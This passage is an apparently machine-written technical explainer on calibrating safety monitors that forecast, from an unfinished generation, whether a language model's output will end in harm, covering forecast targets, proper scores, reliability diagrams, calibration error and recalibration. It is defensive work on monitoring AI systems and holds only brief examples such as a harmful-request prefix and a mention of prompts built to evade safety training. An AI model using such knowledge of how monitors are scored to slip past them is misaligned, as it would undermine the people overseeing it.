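# Calibrating monitors that forecast harmful outputs from incomplete generations

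## What does a monitor predict when an output is only partly written?

Language models write their answers a piece at a time. A safety monitor can read an unfinished answer and give, at each step, a number between 0 and 1, which its operators would like to treat as the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Calibrating the monitor means making that reading accurate, so that about 30% of the partial answers given a forecast of 30% end in harm. Meteorologists have checked rain forecasts this way for decades. Forecasts of harmful text are harder to check because somebody has to decide afterwards what counted as harm, and because monitors that look alike often predict different things.

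### Why the ending stays open

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *ForeSight* (2026), a work on predicting harm very early in an answer, writes this draw as $y_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ the tokens already written, called the *prefix*. The text the model goes on to write is the *continuation*.

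A model samples its output at random, so a prefix does not determine how the output will continue. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which can turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Such cases are not unusual. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers of Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers, had one small model answer each of a large set of harmful prompts eight times, then discarded every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 6,700 training samples when the model answered directly and 13,700 when it reasoned first.

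That reasoning is a *chain of thought*, text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It consists of tokens like any other text, so chance affects it too. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is therefore a poor guide to a reasoning model, and that one has to cut the chain at some sentence and have the model regenerate the rest many times. In one experiment, a model read a résumé and decided whether to offer an interview. On eight prompts that they had picked because the decision varied, it said yes in 46% of runs on average, though each prompt stayed the same between runs.

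### Monitors and judges

A *monitor* is any system that assigns a score to a prefix or to the model's internal state at the end of the prefix.

A *guard model* is a second language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It works with any writing model because its only input is the text, but running it takes extra compute. A *probe* uses the writing model's activations, the internal numbers that the model already computes to produce the next token. In Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, the probe is a logistic regression, little more than a weighted sum, on the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning. *ForeSight* uses only the activations after the first token. Probes take almost no extra compute, but a probe trained on one model is not much use on another.

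Some monitors use the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) give their monitor the fifty most likely tokens at every step, so its input includes likely alternatives to the tokens the model wrote. A simpler signal based on these probabilities performs poorly. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used the lowest token probability in each step of a mathematical solution to detect errors. When they allowed false alarms on about 30% of the correct solutions, this signal caught roughly half of the wrong ones, while a purpose-built verifier caught more than 90%.

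The *judge* is the person or model that reads the finished output and assigns the *outcome label*, harmful or not. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge 41,944 answers from seven open models, and had two people label 1,050 of them as a check. The model agreed with one person on 95% of these and with the other on 93%, but it marked 163 answers harmful, while the first person marked 161 and the second only 103. A monitor's calibration therefore depends on the judge, and a monitor whose forecasts fit the first person's labels would predict far too much harm when measured against the second's. Some judges give a score instead of a verdict. Chan and colleagues turned such scores into labels with a cutoff of 0.5, and a different cutoff would have produced different labels.

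### Four targets that look like one

Take an invented case. A reasoning model gets a dangerous request, reasons for 40 sentences and then answers. Early on the reasoning is heading for a refusal, but around sentence 25 it turns towards compliance. The answer opens with two harmless sentences, and a usable procedure begins at sentence 43. The judge looks only at the answer. Four questions that a monitor might be built to answer have these correct replies:

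| Question | After sentence 10 | After sentence 30 | After sentence 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the output end in harm if the model continues naturally? | yes | yes | yes |
| Would the answer be harmful if the model had to give it now? | no | yes | yes |
| Will harm begin within the next 20 sentences? | no | yes | no, it has begun |
| Is there harm in the text already? | no | no | yes |

Only the question of eventual harm has the same answer throughout a generation. The monitor forecasts one fixed event repeatedly, as a weather service forecasts Saturday's rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. One can therefore compare the whole *forecast path*, the series of forecasts made during one generation, with a single outcome and check whether the forecasts changed sensibly along the way. With the other questions, the event being forecast changes during the generation, so a jump in the score may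 only reflect that change.

Eventual harm is also the target that deserves the name *risk*. Let $Y$ be the outcome label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and let $y_{\le k}$ be the first $k$ tokens. The risk at prefix $k$ is

$$r_k = P(Y = 1 \mid x,\, y_{\le k}).$$

Huang and colleagues use essentially this definition for ProbGuard. The probability is taken over all the continuations the model might write, so $r_k$ depends on more than the words written so far. The same opening carries less risk if the model tends to break off and refuse, and changing how the model samples its tokens can also change the risk. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by including the assumed distribution of continuations in its definition. It draws the continuations from a pool of four models, so its monitor learns to predict the average risk across those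 four, which may not be accurate for a different model.

#### Harm if the model had to answer now

Chan and colleagues cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from there, and labelled the answer. Each label therefore describes the answer the model gives when its reasoning is interrupted at that point. In separate tests, they used the probe to predict the label for a longer chain, which is much closer to forecasting eventual harm.

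The chance that a model would answer correctly if stopped now can differ greatly from the chance that it will finish with the correct answer. The clearest demonstration comes from mathematics, where the outcome is correctness rather than harm. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) note that two chains of reasoning can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, even though immediate answers would be right 75% of the time for one and 25% for the other. They also took 90 points where a model already had the right answer and inserted a sentence claiming an error and proposing a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately afterwards, it was right in only 32% of cases. When it could continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 94% of the time, about as often as without the false hint. A monitor trained on labels from immediate answers would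 have changed its prediction sharply after the hint, making it a poor forecast of the final answer.

#### Harm within the next H steps

A monitor can predict whether something will happen by a deadline, much as a weather forecast gives the chance of rain in the next 24 hours. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines such a target for AI agents that fail at their tasks. With $H = 3$, the score is for failure within the next three steps, and with $H = \infty$, it is for failure at any later point. A low score under a short deadline does not mean that the agent is unlikely to fail eventually.

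#### Harm already in the text

Many streaming guards detect harm in the text written so far. Lenin and colleagues train theirs to give the probability that the response *so far* is unsafe, and they label every token before the harmful passage as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a stricter test for where harm starts. At least 85% of sampled continuations must turn out unsafe or controversial, and a judge, instructed not to predict what follows, must also find the existing words unsafe. The second condition removes most of the forecasting introduced by the first.

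In an answer without a chain of thought, if a harmful passage makes the whole output harmful, then a prefix that already contains harm has a risk of 1. A prefix can also have a high risk before any harm appears, but a perfect detector stays at 0 until the harmful passage arrives, however likely that passage is. For example, Kavumba and colleagues use the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must", which gives no instructions yet but may well have a high risk. In a chain of thought, a harmful prefix can still end in a safe output, since Chan and colleagues found that unsafe-looking reasoning sometimes leads to a safe answer.

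A monitor's notation does not always show whether it forecasts harm or detects it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on blocking harmful exchanges, gives a formula for its basic probe that describes a forecast, the probability that the whole exchange is harmful given the tokens so far. But the paper then changes the training so that the probe can confidently score a prefix as harmless if the exchange becomes harmful only with later text, which moves the probe back towards detection.

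The easiest way to label prefixes for training is to copy the full answer's label to each of them. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever the answer later turns out to be harmful. They are right about classifiers that must call each prefix safe or unsafe, but the objection is weaker for monitors that forecast a probability. If 3.6% of the answers that open with "I" end in harm, a monitor trained on copied labels with the usual logarithmic loss minimizes its loss by giving "I" a risk of 3.6%, which is correct. The copied labels are noisy but unbiased, provided that the training texts come in their natural proportions.

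### Calibration, sharpness and 36 harmful outputs in 1,000

Suppose it rains on 10% of days in some town. A forecaster who says "10%" every morning is perfectly *calibrated*, because it does rain on 10% of those days, but the forecast doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. A second forecaster says "40%" on some mornings and "2%" on others, and it rains on 40% of the first group of days and 2% of the second. This forecaster is also calibrated, and is *sharp* as well, meaning that the forecasts are away from the *base rate* (the overall frequency of rain) and closer to 0% or 100%. Sharpness alone is easy to achieve, since anyone can say "0%" or "100%" every day.

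For outputs, imagine 1,000 of them, of which 36 end in harm. The figure comes from Mishra and colleagues, whose test set had a base rate of 3.56%. It belongs to their mixture, in which about half the prompts carried a malicious label, and even there the rate ran from 1.5% for one model to 6.2% for another. Now let three monitors score the same 1,000 outputs, each at an early prefix:

- The *constant* monitor gives every output 3.6%. It is calibrated and has no sharpness at all.
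- The *two-level* monitor gives 100 outputs a risk of 27% and the other 900 a risk of 1%. In the first group 27 end in harm, in the second 9. It is calibrated and sharper.
- The *inflated* monitor sorts the outputs into the same two groups but gives them 80% and 5%. Its forecasts imply 125 harmful outputs, and there are 36.

The two-level and inflated monitors rank the outputs in the same order, so any measure that depends only on that order, as many published ones do, will give them the same score.

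### Why a score between 0 and 1 need not be a probability

Most classifiers end with a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The resulting score looks like a probability but isn't necessarily one. For example, squaring every score turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25. The scores stay in the same order, but at most one of the two versions can be calibrated.

Training often adds a distortion that one can calculate. Harmful outputs are scarce, so developers tend to show the classifier more of them than it will meet in use. Mishra and colleagues tried several remedies for the scarcity, among them oversampling, which repeats harmful examples until they make up 20% of the training data. Take a classifier that has learned the right probabilities for that enriched mixture. To translate its scores back to a world with 3.6% harm, convert each score $s$ to odds, $s/(1-s)$, and multiply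 by

$$\frac{0.036/0.964}{0.20/0.80} \approx 0.15.$$

A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a risk of about 13%, and a score of 0.9 to about 57%, so nobody should read the scores as risks. This doesn't affect the results of Mishra and colleagues, who chose a cut-off on separate data and reported how well the classifiers sorted the outputs.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets and found that they tend to be overconfident. The problem persists in newer and better classifiers. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard is among the strongest at telling safe from unsafe, yet its probabilities match the observed frequencies comparatively poorly, and it makes more mistakes at over 90% confidence than the guard the paper proposes. These tests measure how well a model classifies the text it is given. A detector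 could pass them all and still be uncalibrated as a forecast of eventual harm, because it was not designed to make that forecast.

### What a calibrated risk is for

An operator can respond to a worrying score by halting the generation, passing it to a stronger verifier or calling in a person, according to Schirmer and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues built a system that uses the second option. A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a classifier that needs more.

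A calibrated risk estimate lets the operator choose between continuing, stopping and checking by comparing their expected losses. In an invented example, letting a harmful output through loses 100 units, stopping a harmless one loses 5, and running a resource-intensive check, assumed for simplicity never to err, loses 2. At risk $r$, the expected loss is $100r$ for continuing, $5(1-r)$ for stopping and 2 for checking. It is therefore best to continue when the risk is below 2%, stop when it is above 60%, and check in between.

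Under this rule, an operator with the two-level monitor checks 100 of the 1,000 outputs and lets 900 run, 9 of them harmful, for a total loss of 1,100. With the constant monitor, which always predicts 3.6%, the operator checks all 1,000, for a loss of 2,000. With the inflated monitor, the operator stops 100 outputs, 73 of them harmless, and checks the other 900, for a loss of 2,165. The inflated monitor has all the information of the two-level monitor, but an operator who takes its numbers at face value does worse than one who knows only the base rate.

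An operator with labelled data could still use the inflated monitor by choosing cut-offs by trial instead of taking its scores at face value. This is often enough for a single alarm with a fixed purpose, and Schirmer and colleagues do roughly this when they set one threshold on whatever signal is available to limit false alarms. But cut-offs found by trial are specific to the costs for which they were chosen. If the expensive check becomes cheaper, or one customer needs more caution than another, the operator has to search again. With a calibrated risk, the operator can calculate the new cut-offs from the new costs.

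## What do calibration, sharpness and proper scores measure at one point in a generation?

A monitor makes many forecasts during a generation, and the simplest check uses only one of them. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 generations, records the monitor's forecast after 50 tokens of each, lets the model finish and has a judge label the outputs. This gives 1,000 pairs of a forecast $f$ and an outcome $y$, and the standard tools of forecast evaluation apply directly. These tools evaluate each forecast individually, as Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) point out for live sports forecasts in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, so they don't test whether the forecasts move sensibly over the course of a generation.

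Suppose again that 36 of the 1,000 outputs end in harm, and consider three monitors. Monitor A gives every output the base rate. Monitors B and C pick out the same 50 outputs, 30 of which are harmful. Of the remaining 950, 6 are harmful. B and C differ in the probabilities they give each group.

| Monitor | Forecast for the 50 | Forecast for the 950 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
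| A | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.0347 | 0.155 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.0063 | 0.0180 | 0.070 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.1060 | 0.405 |

### Scores that reward the true risk

The Brier score of a single forecast is $(f-y)^2$. The logarithmic score, which machine-learning papers call log loss or negative log-likelihood, is $-\ln f$ for a harmful output and $-\ln(1-f)$ for a harmless one. Lower is better for both scores, and the table gives their averages over the 1,000 outputs.

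Both are also *proper*: a forecaster who wants a low expected penalty can do no better than report the true risk. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true risk is $p$ and the monitor forecasts $f$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = f^2 - 2pf + p = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ doesn't depend on the forecast, and $(f-p)^2$ is zero only when $f=p$. For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of $-p\ln f-(1-p)\ln(1-f)$ to zero gives $f=p$ again.

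Some natural-looking penalties fail this test. With the absolute error $|f-y|$, the expected penalty is $p+f(1-2p)$, so the best forecast is 0 for any risk below 50%. On the running example, a monitor that gives 0 to everything has an absolute error of 0.036, about half of A's 0.069, although A has the base rate right. Plain accuracy has the milder defect of giving forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same credit, because it depends only on whether the forecast is on the correct side of one half. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) therefore class it as proper but not strictly proper in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*.

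A's Brier score of 0.0347 looks excellent to anyone used to the 0.25 of a coin-flip forecast. But A knows nothing about any individual output. A constant forecast at base rate $\bar y$ always scores $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, which shrinks as harm gets rarer, and where one output in 1,000 is harmful it is about 0.001. The usual remedy is a *skill score*, which measures the improvement over that constant forecast:

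$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the monitor}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}.$$

B has a skill of about 48%. C's skill is far below zero because its Brier score is three times A's. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, reports a Brier score of 0.0158. That score would mean a skill of about 54% at a base rate of 3.6%, but none at a base rate of 1.6%.

### How the two scores treat small risks

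Most of a good monitor's forecasts are close to zero, because most outputs are harmless. The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize errors in that range very differently. If an output has a true risk of 1% and the monitor forecasts 0.1%, the expected Brier penalty is 0.000081 higher than for a correct forecast, an increase of less than 1%, while the expected logarithmic penalty is 25% higher. The Brier score also penalizes forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% equally, since both miss by 0.9 percentage points. The expected logarithmic penalty rises about five times as much for the understatement as for the overstatement.

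The logarithmic score has no upper limit, though. The penalty for a harmful output is 4.6 if the monitor gave it a probability of 1%, 13.8 if it gave it one in a million, and infinite if it gave it zero. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the guard model Llama Guard 4 has a better Brier score, averaged over seven benchmarks, than the largest version of ShieldGemma, another guard model (0.127 against 0.166), but a far worse log loss (1.69 against 0.51). Always forecasting 50% would give a log loss of 0.69. Llama Guard 4 does much worse than that on log loss, even though it comfortably beats the same constant forecast on the Brier score, presumably because it made some errors with near-total confidence.

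Both scores are valid, but they weight decision thresholds differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that every proper score is a mixture of elementary scores, each corresponding to a decision that an operator takes when the risk passes some threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold $c$ in proportion to $1/(c(1-c))$, so a threshold of 2% counts about thirteen times as much as one of 50%. An operator who starts checking outputs at a risk of 2% therefore has reason to look at the logarithmic score, with a stated lower limit on forecasts so that a single forecast of zero doesn't decide the comparison. The logarithmic score can also be interpreted in terms of money. In the betting scheme in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026), each forecaster's stake grows or shrinks in proportion to the probability it gave to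 what happened. If a monitor gave a harmful output a probability of 0.1% and a rival gave it 1%, the ratio of the monitor's stake to the rival's would fall to a tenth of its previous value.

### Murphy's decomposition

A single score can't tell an operator whether a monitor has poor information or merely attaches the wrong numbers to good information. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two in 1973, in what *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes as the first decomposition of a score. Group the outputs by the forecast they got. Let $n_j$ outputs get the forecast $z_j$, let $o_j$ of these be harmful, and let $n$ be the total. Then the Brier score equals

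$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j n_j\Big(\frac{o_j}{n_j}-z_j\Big)^2}_{\text{reliability}}\;-\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j n_j\Big(\frac{o_j}{n_j}-\bar y\Big)^2}_{\text{resolution}}\;+\;\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

*Reliability* is the calibration error, so a low value is good, despite the name. *Resolution* measures how much the frequency of harm differs between the groups. *Uncertainty* is the score of the constant forecast and does not depend on the monitor.

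| Monitor | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0347 | 0.0347 |
| B | 0 | 0.0167 | 0.0347 | 0.0180 |
| C | 0.0881 | 0.0167 | 0.0347 | 0.1060 |

B and C have the same resolution because they form the same groups. C scores worse than B only because of its calibration error, which an operator can remove without retraining the monitor.

Some real forecasters are in C's position. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, including those from the European weather centre's ensemble, which they call world-leading. The ensemble had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. In their version of the decomposition, its calibration error was 0.066 and its resolution 0.044. The ensemble's forecasts contained more information about rain than two of the three competing forecasts, but its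 probabilities were so poorly calibrated that using the constant forecast would have been better than taking them at face value.

Resolution squares the differences between groups, so it doesn't measure their direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, a classifier that assigns 0 to every positive example and 1 to every negative one. This classifier has the highest possible resolution but the worst possible reliability term, 1. Its scores separate the two classes perfectly, so reversing them would make every prediction correct.

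Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery stated in 2007 that a forecaster should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. For the Brier score, this follows from Murphy's formula. When a monitor is calibrated, $o_j/n_j=z_j$ in every group, so reliability is zero and resolution becomes the variance of the forecasts, a common measure of sharpness. Among calibrated monitors, the one with the most spread-out forecasts therefore has the best score. This need not hold without calibration. C's forecasts have a larger variance than B's (0.020 against 0.017), but the extra spread is error.

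An early prefix also limits how sharp a calibrated monitor can be, because the continuation is still open. Even a monitor that knew the exact risk $r$ of every prefix would have an expected Brier score equal to the average of $r(1-r)$. If the true risk after 50 tokens is 60% for each of the 50 suspicious outputs and 0.63% for each of the rest, then B is perfect, and no monitor that reads only the first 50 tokens can beat 0.0180 on average. If some of the 50 are certain to end in harm and others are certain not to, B is mediocre. With only one outcome label per generation, B gets the same Brier score in both cases. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing ProbGuard's forecasts with targets estimated from sampled continuations.

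### Why ranking measures miss calibration

The most common result in papers on safety monitors is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Monitor A has an AUROC of 0.5. Monitors B and C rank the outputs in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.906.

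The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages a classifier's *precision* (the share of its flags that are right) as the threshold falls and its *recall* (the share of harmful outputs it flags) rises. B and C also have the same AUPRC. F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, both monitors flag the same 50 outputs, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 83%, so both have an F1 of 0.70. Miscalibration can change F1 at a fixed threshold by moving scores across it, but scores of 0.6 and 0.95 count the same when the threshold is 0.5.

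Large gaps between ranking and calibration also occur in practice. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested guard models on prompts written to get around a model's safety training. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on these prompts, but its confidence was off by 34.9 percentage points on average.

The Brier score and log loss both mix calibration with resolution, so neither tests calibration alone, although *Safety Reconstructed* presents them as calibration metrics. In that paper's results, the guard NemoGuard has a slightly larger measured calibration error than the middle-sized ShieldGemma (12.6% against 11.9%) but a better Brier score (0.104 against 0.119). NemoGuard also ranks the texts better, which probably explains its better Brier score.

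### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A *reliability diagram* shows calibration alone by plotting the observed frequency of harm against the forecast. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal, as B's two points do. C's points are both well below it, with a frequency of 0.6 at a forecast of 0.95 and a frequency of 0.006 at a forecast of 0.3.

Most monitors give nearly every output a different score, so there are no ready-made groups to count in. The usual solution divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and compares the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of harm there. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs:

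$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m-\bar f_m\big|.$$

Here $\bar y_m$ is the frequency of harm in bin $m$, and $\bar f_m$ is the average forecast in that bin. The ECE is 0 for A and B and about 0.30 for C.

Research on guard models often uses the name ECE for a different quantity. It bins texts by the model's confidence in its verdict, harmful or safe, and compares that confidence with the verdicts' accuracy. Errors in the two kinds of verdict can then cancel. Suppose a guard gives 100 texts a 10% chance of being harmful, and none are, and gives 100 others a 90% chance, and 80 are. It overstates the risk by ten percentage points in both groups. But its confidence is 90% throughout and its verdicts are right in 180 of 200 cases, so this ECE is zero. Only the version that compares predicted risk with the frequency of harm is adequate for a monitor that has to forecast risk.

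#### What goes wrong with the bins

A reliability diagram depends heavily on the choice of bins. For one of the forecasts at Niamey, Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different results.

Equal-width bins work worse when harm is rare. With ten of them, every forecast below 10% falls into the first. If a monitor gives 1% to 500 outputs and 5% to 500 others, but harm occurs in 5% of the first group and 1% of the second, the average forecast and the frequency of harm in that bin are both 3%. The ECE is then zero, even though the forecasts for the two groups are reversed. Another option is to put equal numbers of outputs in each bin. Yeh, Rice and Dubin (2020), in *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction*, bin by rank because live basketball forecasts cluster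 near 0 and 1 towards the end of a game. But ten equal bins of the running example hold 100 outputs each, so B's 50 suspicious outputs would share a bin with 50 innocuous ones. Evaluating a monitor of rare harm therefore requires narrower bins at the top than a routine analysis provides.

Small samples inflate the ECE. A group of 50 outputs with a true risk of 60% will seldom contain exactly 30 harmful ones. The typical deviation is nearly three outputs, or more than five percentage points, and because the ECE takes absolute values, such deviations add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and measured its ECE on samples of 200 with 15 equal-width bins. The ECE was systematically large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and bins holding equal numbers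 of examples reduced it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the bias for a squared version of the ECE and shows that, for models that are right at least half the time, it shrinks as accuracy rises, so a more accurate model can look better calibrated when it isn't.

Coarse bins have the opposite fault because errors inside a bin cancel, as in the example with 1% and 5%. No choice of bins removes the difficulty completely. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared version can be consistent without some assumption about how the frequency of harm varies with the forecast.

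#### Easy cases and lopsided errors

For safety monitors, the most serious problem is probably that ECE weights each gap by its share of the outputs. If B gave the 50 suspicious outputs 0.95 instead of 0.6, an operator who trusted it would expect 47 or 48 of them to be harmful, but only 30 would be. Yet these outputs are 5% of the total, so the ECE would be $0.05\times0.35$, or less than 2%. The 950 easy outputs keep the ECE low even though the error is in the forecasts that would trigger an intervention. An evaluation should therefore report the gap among high forecasts separately, with the number of outputs it is based on.

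A bad classifier can also have a low ECE. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guards on seven safety benchmarks converted to one format, with about half of the items harmful. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE (12.7%) but missed the largest share of harmful items (54%).

Hu also computes the ECE separately for harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags 85% of benign content, has an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones. The split clearly shows the direction of the model's errors, but it doesn't test calibration. B is perfectly calibrated, yet the same calculation would give it an ECE of about 50% on harmful outputs, because it gave 30 of them only 60% and the other 6 less than 1%. Calibration concerns how often outputs with the same forecast turn out harmful, so selecting outputs by how they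 ended makes any monitor that is less than certain look miscalibrated.

#### Better estimates

Dimitriadis and colleagues derive the bins from the data, assuming only that the frequency of harm doesn't fall as the forecast rises. They sort the outputs by forecast and start with each outcome in its own bin. Wherever a bin has a higher frequency of harm than the next one, they merge the two, and they repeat this until the frequencies never decrease. Six outputs with the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 would end up with frequencies of 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. This procedure is called isotonic regression, and plotting its result against the forecasts gives what they call a CORP reliability diagram. In their simulations, it was closer to the truth than fixed or rank-based bins at every sample size. It also handles the upside-down classifier, whose outcomes all merge into one bin with no resolution.

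The diagram has bands showing how far a calibrated monitor's curve would stray by chance. They are based on the assumption that the cases are independent or at least exchangeable, so they would be too narrow if many answers came from a few prompts. When harm is rare, the bands are wide even if the assumption holds. For example, 30 harmful outputs out of 50 are compatible with a true frequency of about 46% to 74%, and 6 out of 950 are compatible with about 0.2% to 1.4%.

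If a single number is required, some estimators are less biased than the standard ECE. Roelofs and colleagues recommend either subtracting an estimate of the bias from each bin or using as many equal-sized bins as possible without the observed frequency falling from one bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a correction to the forecasts and measures how much it improves them on held-out data. A badly fitted correction can only lower this estimate, so noise no longer makes calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated.

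*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that the ECE, in its exact form without bins, is discontinuous. Suppose a monitor forecasts 0.5 for each of 100 outputs and half are harmful, so it is calibrated. If the forecast for each harmful output drops to 0.499 and the others rise to 0.501, everything at 0.499 is harmful and nothing at 0.501 is. The ECE jumps from 0 to about 0.5, though no forecast has moved by more than 0.001. A different family of measures addresses this problem, including the *distance to calibration*, which *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) defines as the smallest average change that would make the forecasts calibrated. In this example it is at most 0.001.

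The distance is awkward to compute, but the *smooth calibration error* approximates it. This error is the largest average of $w(f)(y-f)$ that any weight $w$ can produce, provided $w$ changes gradually with the forecast $f$. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that dropping the requirement of gradual change turns the measure into the ECE. A related measure, SmoothECE, averages over neighbouring forecasts instead of binning them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies it to language models with a smoothing width of 0.05, so that the results are comparable with older binned ones. For a monitor with a base rate of 3.6%, that width would blur together nearly all the forecasts that matter for an early warning, so a much smaller width or a scale based on log-odds would work better.

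None of these measures rewards sharpness. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that it was hard to choose between two ways of correcting a classifier from SmoothECE plots until the plots also showed sharpness. For a monitor, the sensible minimum is a proper score, its skill and a reliability diagram that shows how many outputs each part of the curve is based on.

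### Recalibration

Since C's only fault is its numbers, an operator can repair it with a function that translates old scores into new ones. *Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression to the outcomes, with the log-odds of the score as its input:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = a\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b.$$

Fitting it to C gives $a\approx1.44$ and $b\approx-3.84$. This maps 0.95 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.0063, so the recalibrated forecasts match B's and C's Brier score falls from 0.106 to 0.018. The order of the outputs stays the same as long as $a$ is positive, so the AUROC doesn't change.

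*Temperature scaling* is the special case with $b=0$ and $a=1/T$. Every general-purpose model in Hu's test was overconfident, and the best temperatures lay between 2.7 and 9.0. A temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. Fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. But a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, so the method can't correct a monitor that overstates risk at every score. The temperature that lowers C's 0.95 to 0.6 also raises its 0.3 to 0.47, although the right value for that score is below 0.01. Temperature scaling therefore suits a balanced benchmark better than a stream of mostly harmless outputs.

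*Isotonic regression*, the merging procedure behind the CORP diagram, can also translate scores into risks. It can follow any rising curve, which Platt scaling can't, but it needs more data. If the three highest-scoring outputs in a small sample happen to be harmful, it assigns such scores a risk of 100%. If the few hundred lowest-scoring outputs happen to be harmless, it assigns their scores a risk of exactly zero, and a single later harmful output with such a score makes the logarithmic score infinite. With only 36 harmful examples, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice.

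Neither method can add information. *Gate AI* reports that isotonic regression cut the detector's ECE from 0.0081 to 0.0016, but the Brier score only from 0.0158 to 0.0153. In Murphy's terms, there was little reliability error to remove, and the rest of the score comes from outputs that the detector can't tell apart. Recalibration also needs scores that differ. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that gives its verdict directly with one that reasons first. A single temperature cut the direct guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning guard had 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which left almost no variation for a threshold or recalibration to use. When the threshold allowed only 1% false positives, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

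The translation from scores to probabilities has to be fitted on data that resemble those on which the monitor will run, then tested on separate data. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* shows that the gains are modest when the fitting data don't match. It fitted its temperatures on one small set of prompts. On model responses, these temperatures lowered the original Llama Guard's average ECE from 22.7% to 19.4%, but raised that of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard beforehand, from 11.4% to 14.5%. The paper also tested a method that needs no labelled data, which feeds the guard a blank text and divides out any bias in its output. This helped most guards a little on prompts, but raised MD-Judge's ECE on responses to 33.3%.

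Operators often choose the method with the lowest ECE, which isn't safe either. Roelofs and colleagues compared the method chosen this way with the one chosen by a more careful estimate of calibration error, and the two matched for three of the ten image classifiers they tested. Choosing by a proper score on held-out data is better, because a proper score also penalizes a loss of resolution.

### Correcting for a different base rate

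One kind of miscalibration needs no fitting, because its size follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that an output is harmful, given what the monitor has seen, are the product of two factors:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

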